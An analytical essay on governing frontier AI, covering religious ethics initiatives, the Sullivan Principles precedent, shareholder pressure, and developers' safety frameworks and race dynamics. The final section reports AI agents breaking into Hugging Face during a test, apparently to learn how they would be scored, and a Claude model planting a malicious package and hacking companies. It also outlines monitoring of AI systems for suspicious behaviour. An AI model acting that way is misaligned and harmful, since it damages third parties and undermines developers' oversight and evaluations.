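The oldest of these efforts is the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), a document of a few pages that the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics academy, launched on 28 February 2020. It ends with six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. IBM was among the first signatories. Eastern religious leaders joined in July 2024 at a gathering whose hosts included a Japanese interfaith body, an Emirati peace forum and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate (IBM, 2024). When Salesforce joined in October 2025, the academy's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier corporate signatories, alongside the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, many universities and representatives of all the major religions. Of the five American developers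 that speak up most about regulation, only Microsoft is among the companies the academy named.

To sign the Rome Call, an organisation must make concrete commitments to apply its principles, promote them to others, give the Call visibility and report on what it has done. In return, the Rome Call website offers membership of a network and visibility for the endorsement. The website mentions no inspector, no deadline for the reports and no procedure for expelling a signatory. Tech Monitor describes the Call as a non-legally binding agreement. The Call implies that promises alone would not suffice, since it describes values, principles and "in some cases, legal regulations" as indispensable, and it singles out facial recognition as a technology that needed new rules.

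The principles are also too vague to settle hard cases. The first says that AI systems must, in principle, be explainable, and the web version, Rome Call's *The Call*, requires systems to be "understandable to all". Olah said at the Vatican that AI models remain mysterious in important ways even to the people who train them. A strict reading of the first principle would therefore forbid every frontier model now on sale. No signatory seems to read it that way, and the Call does not assign anyone to decide whether they should.

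The Faith-AI Covenant is a newer attempt at common principles. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva body that works on extremism and child protection, organises it with Precognition, a consultancy headed by Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who went into British politics. The first roundtable, in New York in the spring of 2026, brought representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI together with Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint groups, among others. Shields hopes companies will eventually abide by a set of norms informed by many faiths. One participant, Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, said this is difficult because religious communities have different priorities.

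A meeting in Paris followed, and then one in Nairobi on 13 October. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reports that the Nairobi participants discussed tools that translate extremist recruitment material into Swahili and Somali, and the effect of AI on children's emotional development. Both subjects concern how people use AI systems, and a company could act on every suggestion without changing its plans for its next frontier model. Shields said in Nairobi that the purpose "is not to slow innovation, but to ensure it is guided by conscience". The organisers want principles and voluntary commitments. They plan further meetings in Asia and a final one in Abu Dhabi in 2027.

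The Covenant also does poorly on independence. Precognition advises companies and governments on AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. The organisers say they draw on the example of the United Arab Emirates, which combines interfaith work with heavy investment in AI. None of this shows bad faith, but a body that asks companies for promises is in a better position to judge those companies if it does not also want them as clients.

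### Lawmakers and diplomats

Popes have influenced legislators more than companies, though usually slowly. According to Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on industrial labour helped inspire child labour laws, shorter working hours and Europe's Christian Democratic parties over the following decades. By the same account, *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's letter on the environment, moved opinion polls slightly but had no obvious lasting effect on climate policy.

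Leo XIV has reached the people who make policy. In November 2025 he told a Vatican conference attended by European politicians and by executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI that governments should update data protection laws to protect children. In May of that year JD Vance, the US vice-president and a Catholic, had said that the American government was not equipped to give moral leadership on AI and that he thought the Church was, but his remark did not commit the government to anything. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both predate the encyclical, and nobody has shown that any provision of a later law came from it. The 1891 encyclical took much longer than seven months to affect legislation, so little can be concluded from the lack of evidence so far.

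The Church has had longer to work on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. It also takes part in the talks directly, because the Holy See is a party to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, under which states have discussed the subject for 13 years. In August 2024 its envoy, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, asked for a legally binding instrument and an immediate moratorium until states had agreed on one, Vatican News reported. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* reports that the Holy See repeated both demands in a position paper of 19 November 2026.

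Two days later the conference agreed to draw up rules within two years, but it did not adopt a moratorium. More than 95 states had spoken in favour of a treaty during the week, but the final text leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to Avvenire's *A Ginevra un'Intesa di facciata sui killer robot* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, and activists accused Russia and the United States of using this to weaken the text, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. The Holy See has the same formal right to block, but this is of little use to a state that wants more rules, because blocking a weak text would have left it with no text at all. It is also hard to say how much of the progress is due to the Church, since the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and a long campaign by non-profits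 pressed for the same thing.

### Shareholders and employees

Churches, religious orders and their pension funds own shares, which allow them to put proposals to companies' annual meetings. In June 2026 the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Shopify, an e-commerce company that uses AI heavily, to pledge respect for human rights in its use of the technology. BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports that 86.14% of the votes went against it. Shopify's chief executive holds 40% of the votes through a special founder share and his other stock. The group that filed the proposal for the church estimated that 26.7% of independent shareholders supported it, so his votes explain only part of the defeat.

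Faith-based investors have also used shareholder proposals to question developers of frontier models. In spring 2026, Mercy Investment Services, which manages money for a Catholic order of sisters, and the Presbyterian Life & Witness joined proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent. They asked each company how it would keep its climate promises while building data centres for AI, according to Exame's *Acionistas cobram explicações de gigantes de tecnologia sobre IA e clima* (2026). The proposals were about electricity and would not have limited any model. All three boards opposed them, and at Meta and Alphabet, shares with extra votes make it very hard for outsiders to win a majority.

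Such defeats are normal. By the end of May 2026, American shareholders had voted on about 80 proposals in favour of environmental, social or governance measures. None passed, and average support was 13.3%, according to EIN Presswire's *ESG and Anti-ESG Shareholder Proposals in 2026* (2026). Investors may soon lose the chance to vote on such proposals. In September the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which has governed the filing of shareholder proposals for more than eighty years, according to a response from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2026).

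Employees have more direct influence over a developer, because it cannot train a model without them. Gina Christian (2026) reported in *Experts*, an article for the Catholic agency OSV News, that by late September 2026 close to 1,400 people at frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. Two Catholic specialists she interviewed welcomed the calls for a slowdown and saw the Church as already helping to shape the debate. They may be right, but her article does not show that the signatories acted on religious grounds. Amodei and another Anthropic co-founder also signed, so the statement was hardly a protest against management. There is no documented case of an engineer at one of these companies stopping or delaying a model out of religious conviction.

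### The critics

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence and was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, calls the companies' outreach to faith leaders "at best" a distraction from more important matters, such as regulation and the control of AI systems. Shields replies that regulation can't keep up, and that religious leaders, who have billions of followers, have long experience in looking after people's moral safety.

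The speed argument does not help the Covenant much. The Covenant first met in the spring of 2026 and is due to launch in 2027, while a single order from the US Commerce Department took two models offline in June. Chowdhury's charge of distracting legislators from regulation fits the Covenant, with its voluntary commitments, better than it fits the Vatican. Leo's encyclical demands law and independent oversight, and the Holy See has argued for years for a binding treaty on weapons.

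Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that the companies assume they will build the systems and then ask how to make the result good. Baker wants people to ask "whether we want to be building these things at all". Olah's speech supports this objection to some extent. He said the leaders Anthropic consulted shared the conviction that *if* this technology is coming, it must go well. This leaves out the choice Baker wants to discuss. The best evidence against the objection comes from Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who took part in one of Anthropic's meetings. She says the company first explained its models in lay terms, and the group then discussed questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. The agenda she describes was broad, but she does not report that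 anyone asked whether to go on building the systems.

Brian Boyd, who works with faith groups for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sees "some aspect of PR" in the companies' interest, but also a belated recognition of moral obligation and honest questioning by some of the people who work there. Meghan Sullivan came to a similar view of Anthropic. She said in April that a year earlier she would not have called it a company that cares about religious ethics. She found its staff intellectually curious and the meetings "pretty nerdy" in a good way. Her view carries some weight because she had also met with other technology companies and was less impressed. Still, a company can be curious without giving anything up. If a developer gave up revenue on religious advice, that would do much to allay the suspicion that its interest is PR, but none is known to have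 done so.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, thinks the companies misunderstand religion by treating it as a rule book from which they can extract moral principles. That picture suits scriptural religions such as Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but it distorts traditions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, adds that living traditions learn from one another organically, whereas AI "just throws it all together". Even counting "more than 15" groups assumes that religions come in separate, comparable units. The historian Tomoko Masuzawa argues that European scholars drew the boundaries around Buddhism and Hinduism.

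Anthropic answers that it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition and is looking for accumulated thinking about how good character forms. The reminder tool partly supports this, because it drew on an idea about relationships between people rather than a rule from scripture. But the researchers then replaced the mentor with a short text. Keane could fairly say that this turned a relationship back into a set of rules, since a mentor knows the person and can reject an excuse, whereas the tool could only repeat Claude's own commitments to it.

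### A minister's code for companies in South Africa

Religious pressure on companies has partly worked before. The best-documented case is the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct that Leon Sullivan, a Black Baptist minister from Philadelphia, wrote for American firms in apartheid South Africa. Sullivan joined the board of General Motors in 1971. At his first meeting as a director, an Episcopal bishop presented a shareholder resolution calling on the company to leave South Africa, and Sullivan spoke in favour of it. The resolution won 1.29% of the shares voted, according to *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman 2003), the main source for what follows.

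He then turned to reform from within. On 1 March 1977 he launched a voluntary six-point code, with twelve large companies as its first signatories (Webb, 2023, *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*). Signatories agreed to desegregate their workplaces, give equal pay for equal work, train Black employees, promote more of them and help to improve their lives outside work. They did not have to break South African law, which reserved many skilled jobs for white people. At first they did not have to recognise trade unions either, apparently because several important companies refused to.

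Companies had little enthusiasm for the code until campus pressure gave them a reason to sign it. In June 1976 police fired on student demonstrators in Soweto, and the uprising that followed revived the campaign against apartheid on American campuses. By the spring of 1977 students were occupying university buildings to demand that their universities sell shares in companies doing business in South Africa. Harvard and then other universities compromised by keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform, and the new code was the only available way to identify them. Seidman counts 78 signatories in 1977 and 112 by 1985, out of about 250 American companies in South Africa.

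The investors also forced the companies to accept individual ratings. The signatories had planned to publish only a combined report on everybody's progress, which was useless to a fund deciding whose shares to sell. So Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, began to publish a rating for each company. The signatories paid about $250,000 a report through annual fees. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986) puts those fees at $1,200 to $8,400 per company, depending on worldwide sales.

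An outside firm, Arthur D. Little, did the grading, but it was not very independent. It did no research and relied on questionnaires that the companies' local managers filled in. It did not ask workers or unions. The only item based entirely on verified figures was the money a company gave to community projects, and managers soon learned that these gifts raised their grade. Some managers' bonuses depended on the grade. Managers competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances, and gave less attention to desegregation and promotion. By June 1985 companies had spent more than $15 million this way, and nobody had measured what good it did.

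In the workplaces, the share of supervisors who were Black, "coloured" or Asian rose from 3% in 1977 to 16% in 1993. Seidman found no evidence that the signatories narrowed the gap between Black and white wages. Some companies with top grades never recognised a union that represented Black workers. Black union activists interviewed in the mid-1980s had usually not heard of the Sullivan Principles.

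Leon Sullivan himself stopped relying on voluntary compliance. By 1984 he was testifying for a bill to make major parts of his code compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms. The Heritage Foundation complained about this in *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*. He got part of what he wanted in October 1986, when the U.S. Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. Section 207 required Americans who employed more than 25 people in South Africa to implement a code close to his, which now included a minimum wage and the right to form unions.

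A company that ignored the code lost only the help of American officials in marketing its exports abroad, and section 603 ruled out any other penalty for failing to implement it. False statements in a required report could bring a $10,000 civil penalty, or up to $1 million and two years in prison if they were wilful. The law therefore punished lying about compliance more heavily than failing to comply. In terms of the deterrence condition, it raised p, the chance of detection, but left S close to zero for any firm that did not need officials' help with its exports.

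In May 1985 Sullivan, the code's author, gave South Africa two years to abolish apartheid and said that he would otherwise call on all American companies to leave. As the deadline approached, he claimed the backing of pension funds and other investors with $50 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Warns Withdrawal of U.S. Firms in S. Africa Could Snowball*. On 3 June 1987, three days after the deadline, he asked the remaining companies, nearly 200 of them, to leave within nine months and called for a trade embargo. He said that many companies had made great strides, but that the main pillars of apartheid still stood and Black South Africans still could not vote. Asked whether the principles could survive his departure, he replied, "Well, they kept the Ten Commandments without Moses." The Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reported that the signatories'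 council regretted his decision and promised to continue without him.

The campaign against apartheid helps to explain why the Rome Call has had so little visible effect, though the comparison is imperfect because that campaign had a simple demand that any company could meet by selling a subsidiary. Leon Sullivan's code began as the same kind of document, a minister's list of principles with corporate signatures. Companies took it seriously once large investors made their shareholdings depend on it, and no comparable group of investors has done this for the Rome Call. Investors would not need to win votes, since the resolution of 1971 failed completely and companies later responded to the threat that universities and pension funds would sell their shares. Investors could make the same threat against Anthropic after its planned share sale, even though the company's share structure will leave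 public investors almost no control. The effect is less certain, because studies at the time found that changes in a company's Sullivan grade did not greatly affect its share price.

Seidman also suggests that the code grew stricter only because activists refused to be satisfied with it. They wanted companies to leave South Africa altogether, which made each tightening of the code look moderate to executives. If she is right, Shields and Meghan Sullivan may need Baker and Chowdhury, because a developer with only polite critics has little reason to concede anything to them.

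Leon Sullivan also set a deadline for his approach to work, and acted when it failed. Neither the Rome Call nor the Faith-AI Covenant sets a deadline.

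## Developers' own safety rules and how they have held

A developer can hold a model back itself, whereas a church can only urge it to. The developer's staff also learn about the model first, because they see test results during training and can ask the colleague who built a faulty part what went wrong. A regulator has to get this information from them. In November 2026 an outside evaluator reported publicly that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The evaluator could find this out only because Anthropic had shared internal data and let its researchers give interviews, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

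Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, months before the EU had the power to demand access to it. The company amended its safety framework five times between February and July that year, while California is due to review its definition of a frontier model annually.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that build on frameworks companies tried first. Anthropic is now trying another rule, which is to wait 14 days after training a more capable model before using it for research on the next one. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic's own wait is shorter than the one he wants for all developers, presumably because a developer that waited three months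 alone would fall behind.

These are good reasons to think that developers can govern themselves. It is harder to know whether they will when that means losing a lead or giving up a product, and safety frameworks are an attempt to settle that question in advance.

### From threshold to decision

In a safety framework, a company names a capability that would be dangerous without extra protection, tests its models for it, and promises to add safeguards once a model has it. Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Google DeepMind became the third company to have one in May 2024, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

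AI that does AI research is a useful example because all three leading developers' rules cover it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in pace, with two years' progress in one, and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's illustration, the effective scale of models normally grows ninefold a year because computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a single year.

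OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. It reaches Critical if it is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can, for several months, produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework, which dates from April 2025, as the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise defines capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without further protection. Its April revision treats automated research together with misalignment.

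Anthropic's safety testing has come to rely more on judgment. Its first policy named tests in advance. In 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold, reasoning that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise false alarms. That makes sense scientifically, but it also means that a warning depends on opinion rather than a test result. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded in its policy log that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and it revised the definition of this threshold again in April and in July.

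Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if a company's research would otherwise have slowed by now but AI tools did enough of the work to keep the overall pace level. Its reasoning is that a level pace does not suggest that progress is about to accelerate out of control. That may be right, but a company could then hand over most of its research to AI without meeting the test of pace.

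Companies' rules vary a good deal in what they require after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's are the strictest on paper. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and at Critical OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's April version raised the standard of protection against theft for models that people could misuse. The new standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic keeps protections, including programs that screen requests and answers, for models that could help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but for automated research it lists plans instead.

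No outsider makes the final decision under any of these frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, make it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Frontier Risk calls Google's new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

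The same people, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, can also propose changes to the rules, which the board approves after consulting the company's trustees. Some amendments have come at convenient times for the company. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it put the standard into effect when it released Claude Opus 4. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the dangers in question hardly depended on it. In 2024 the company had found that it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and the next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic disclosed the delay itself, and rushed tests are probably worse. Still, a rule does little to constrain a company that loosens it after each breach.

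OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, describes the new structure as an improvement but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. Amendments can also tighten a policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trustees the power to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

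### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors, may therefore have done more than the safety policy to prompt the disclosure.

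In the original prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it dropped its statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold, and declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen in current ones.

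The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and had written in the Mythos technical report that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. The policy allows for this, since Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling. This is sensible, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done, and a company that waited for them would always be late. Anthropic may have been late anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July.

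The policy attaches five plans to this threshold:

- ambitious research into protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- central records of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by employees and by AI systems;
- systematic tests of how Claude tends to behave, including attempts to fool the tests themselves;
- an in-house team, or an automated system, that finds more ways around Claude's safeguards than the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to look for them;
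- published risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outsider.

Anthropic finished its automated attack system before it declared the threshold met. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October, almost three months early. Between April and September, Anthropic compared the system's results on safeguards against biological weapons with those of its paid outsiders, and graded the comparison itself.

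None of the five plans requires Anthropic to stop training or to withhold a model. The stricter conditions appear in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. There, Anthropic argues that a developer at this stage should be able to make a strong case that no one could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, including leading states and insiders as senior as the chief executive. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Outside review is compulsory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not think its newest release had crossed it.

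A year earlier the consequences could have been more serious, because Anthropic's first policy, as GovAI explains, promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

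*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, replies that people had relied on the old promises and asks how much the company had profited from that reliance. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, maintains that the specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. His argument would be easier to accept if the old policy had been tested before the change, but Anthropic removed the promise to pause less than nine months before it reached a point where the promise might have mattered.

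The company did then slow down, though its policy did not require it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic now wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, while smaller research projects continue. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

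The last figure supports the idea that a delay can provide real protection. It also suggests that a company known for caution had a lot to fix. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI is now finding across the industry.

### Who can overrule management

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of trustees who elect most of the company's directors and may not directly own its shares. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models with the dangers that other developers' models pose anyway. This veto is well placed, because a company in a race will be most tempted by that argument. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so presumably decides whether the argument played a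 large enough role for the veto to apply.

The Trust's greater power is indirect, because a board whose majority it has elected could replace the chief executive. But Amodei and his six co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, through a single special share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. The blogger also finds that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left, but that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

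Because the founders hold a majority of the votes, other shareholders cannot overrule them, whether they are cautious or reckless. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and that the company's value reached $2 trillion that day before falling to about $1.3 trillion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced what he called costly delays. Investors who disliked this could sell, but they could not outvote the founders. The arrangement depends on the founders staying cautious, but they have much to lose, and the company cannot afford to hold back its products for long. In its November filing, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

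Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter) controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards or halt a release, a power OpenAI confirmed in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On paper, this is stronger than any power Anthropic's trustees have, because the committee can stop a model without first replacing anyone. However, when the structure took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

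A legal right to overrule management can fail in practice, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that then controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but could not enforce their decision against the employees' opposition. At Anthropic, employees' votes could also decide a disagreement between the founders and the Trust. Employees may well care about safety, but many of them own shares that will be worth more if their company stays ahead of its competitors.

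### Why careful developers race

Even a developer whose directors, founders and employees all want to be careful has to think about its rivals. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to hold back or race. Each cell in the table shows A's result first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

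If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing leaves A better off by 1 whatever B does, so economists call it A's dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back.

If racing carries an expected penalty (p × S in the deterrence condition) of 1.1, a lone racer gets 2.9, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If both race, each gets 0.9, and either could get 1 by holding back instead. Holding back is now the dominant strategy, so neither races or incurs the penalty. Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect. But if the chance of detection is only one in four, the sanction itself must exceed 4, which is a lone racer's entire payoff before any penalty.

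The penalty also has to apply to both A and B. If it applies only to A, A will hold back and B will race, which is the worst result for A and the best for B. An American developer could reasonably raise this objection to a law that does not bind its Chinese competitors.

With his Race to the Top, Amodei in effect claims that companies can change these payoffs without a regulator. If careful conduct attracts recruits and customers worth more than 1, holding back is again the dominant strategy, but nobody has measured that benefit. The appeal to recruits that Amodei describes may well be enough to spread a practice such as publishing a risk report, but it seems less likely to make up for losing the lead. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that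 this encourages others to race towards both better safety practice and superintelligence, and that the practice at the "top" is still far from adequate.

Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can also avoid a race if each holds back for as long as the other does, and races permanently after the first breach. Holding back brings a developer 3 in every round, while a breach brings 4 once and 2 in each round after that. If w is the weight a developer gives each round compared with the one before, holding back is worth 3/(1 − w) in total and a breach is worth 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Holding back is therefore at least as good whenever w is one half or more, which is not a demanding condition for an ordinary business. The arrangement fails if a developer expects one breach to give it a permanent lead, because the later rounds then hardly count, or if neither company can see what the other is training.

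Anthropic has written a version of this conditional cooperation into an appendix to its policy. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors can make that case, it will delay until it can too. Anthropic would lose little by delaying in the first situation, and in the second those competitors would already be careful. Neither commitment covers a close race against rivals whose precautions are poor or unknown, which is probably the present situation, since by Amodei's account American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

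OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar escape clause. The company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after publicly acknowledging the change and checking that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Such clauses are reasonable for each company on its own, but together they mean that the least careful developer can loosen the others' rules.

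The table leaves out the possibility of disaster. Suppose both developers think an all-out race would probably end in disaster, so that racing together is worth 0 to each instead of 2. The best reply to a racing rival is then to hold back and accept 1, so racing is no longer the dominant strategy. How developers behave therefore depends partly on how dangerous they believe a race to be. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its business would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that in October Anthropic released Opus 5.5 after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, only weeks after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Both the statement and the release look like the conduct of a company that thinks the table's original payoffs apply.

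The six-week delay does not fit the table so well. If a typical lead is three months, Anthropic gave up half of it with no promise from anyone to do the same. The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because the company had just released two new models and better security also protects its own secrets. Still, a purely self-interested developer would not have delayed.

### Models held back

Mythos is the clearest case of a developer limiting its own model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose, without any legal requirement, to give access only to selected organisations, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. In June it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2,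 are variants of one underlying model, and Observer reports that Mythos goes only to organisations Anthropic has vetted for work in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

The April restriction gave defenders about two months and then became two levels of access. That may be about as much as self-governance can achieve with a valuable model. The delay is still useful, because a hospital or a bank can fix many weaknesses in two months. Anthropic also kept part of its income throughout, so it is hard to infer from Mythos that a developer would withhold a model it could not sell to anyone.

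In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is the strictest rule in any of the three frameworks. Evidence that a model might reach the level does not trigger the rule, however, and OpenAI itself decides when the evidence is strong enough. OpenAI held back Astra 6.1 in September, but the rule did not keep Astra models from the public for long, as GPT-6 Astra was on the market by late October.

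Anthropic's latest restriction is wider because, along with the delay to pretraining, the company has paused the general release of some new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. It has set no public date for ending the pause and will judge for itself when the systems are good enough.

### Agents that broke into other people's systems

All these restrictions govern who outside the company may use a model, but the worst incidents of 2026 began with models that the developers were testing or using themselves. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted information on how the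 test would score them. Keeping the models off the market could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing that a safety framework calls for.

Anthropic reported incidents of its own on 30 July. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in the real public library from which Python programmers download software, and links to an earlier story about Claude hacking three real companies. Anthropic had handled Mythos more cautiously than its other models, and the restrictions on customers worked as intended, but the model still did damage.

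By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The company deserves some credit, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of these cases. But the number is hard to interpret, because OpenAI chose what to publish and nobody outside knows how many tasks its agents carried out without trouble. A longer list than Anthropic's could mean worse models, heavier use or more candour.

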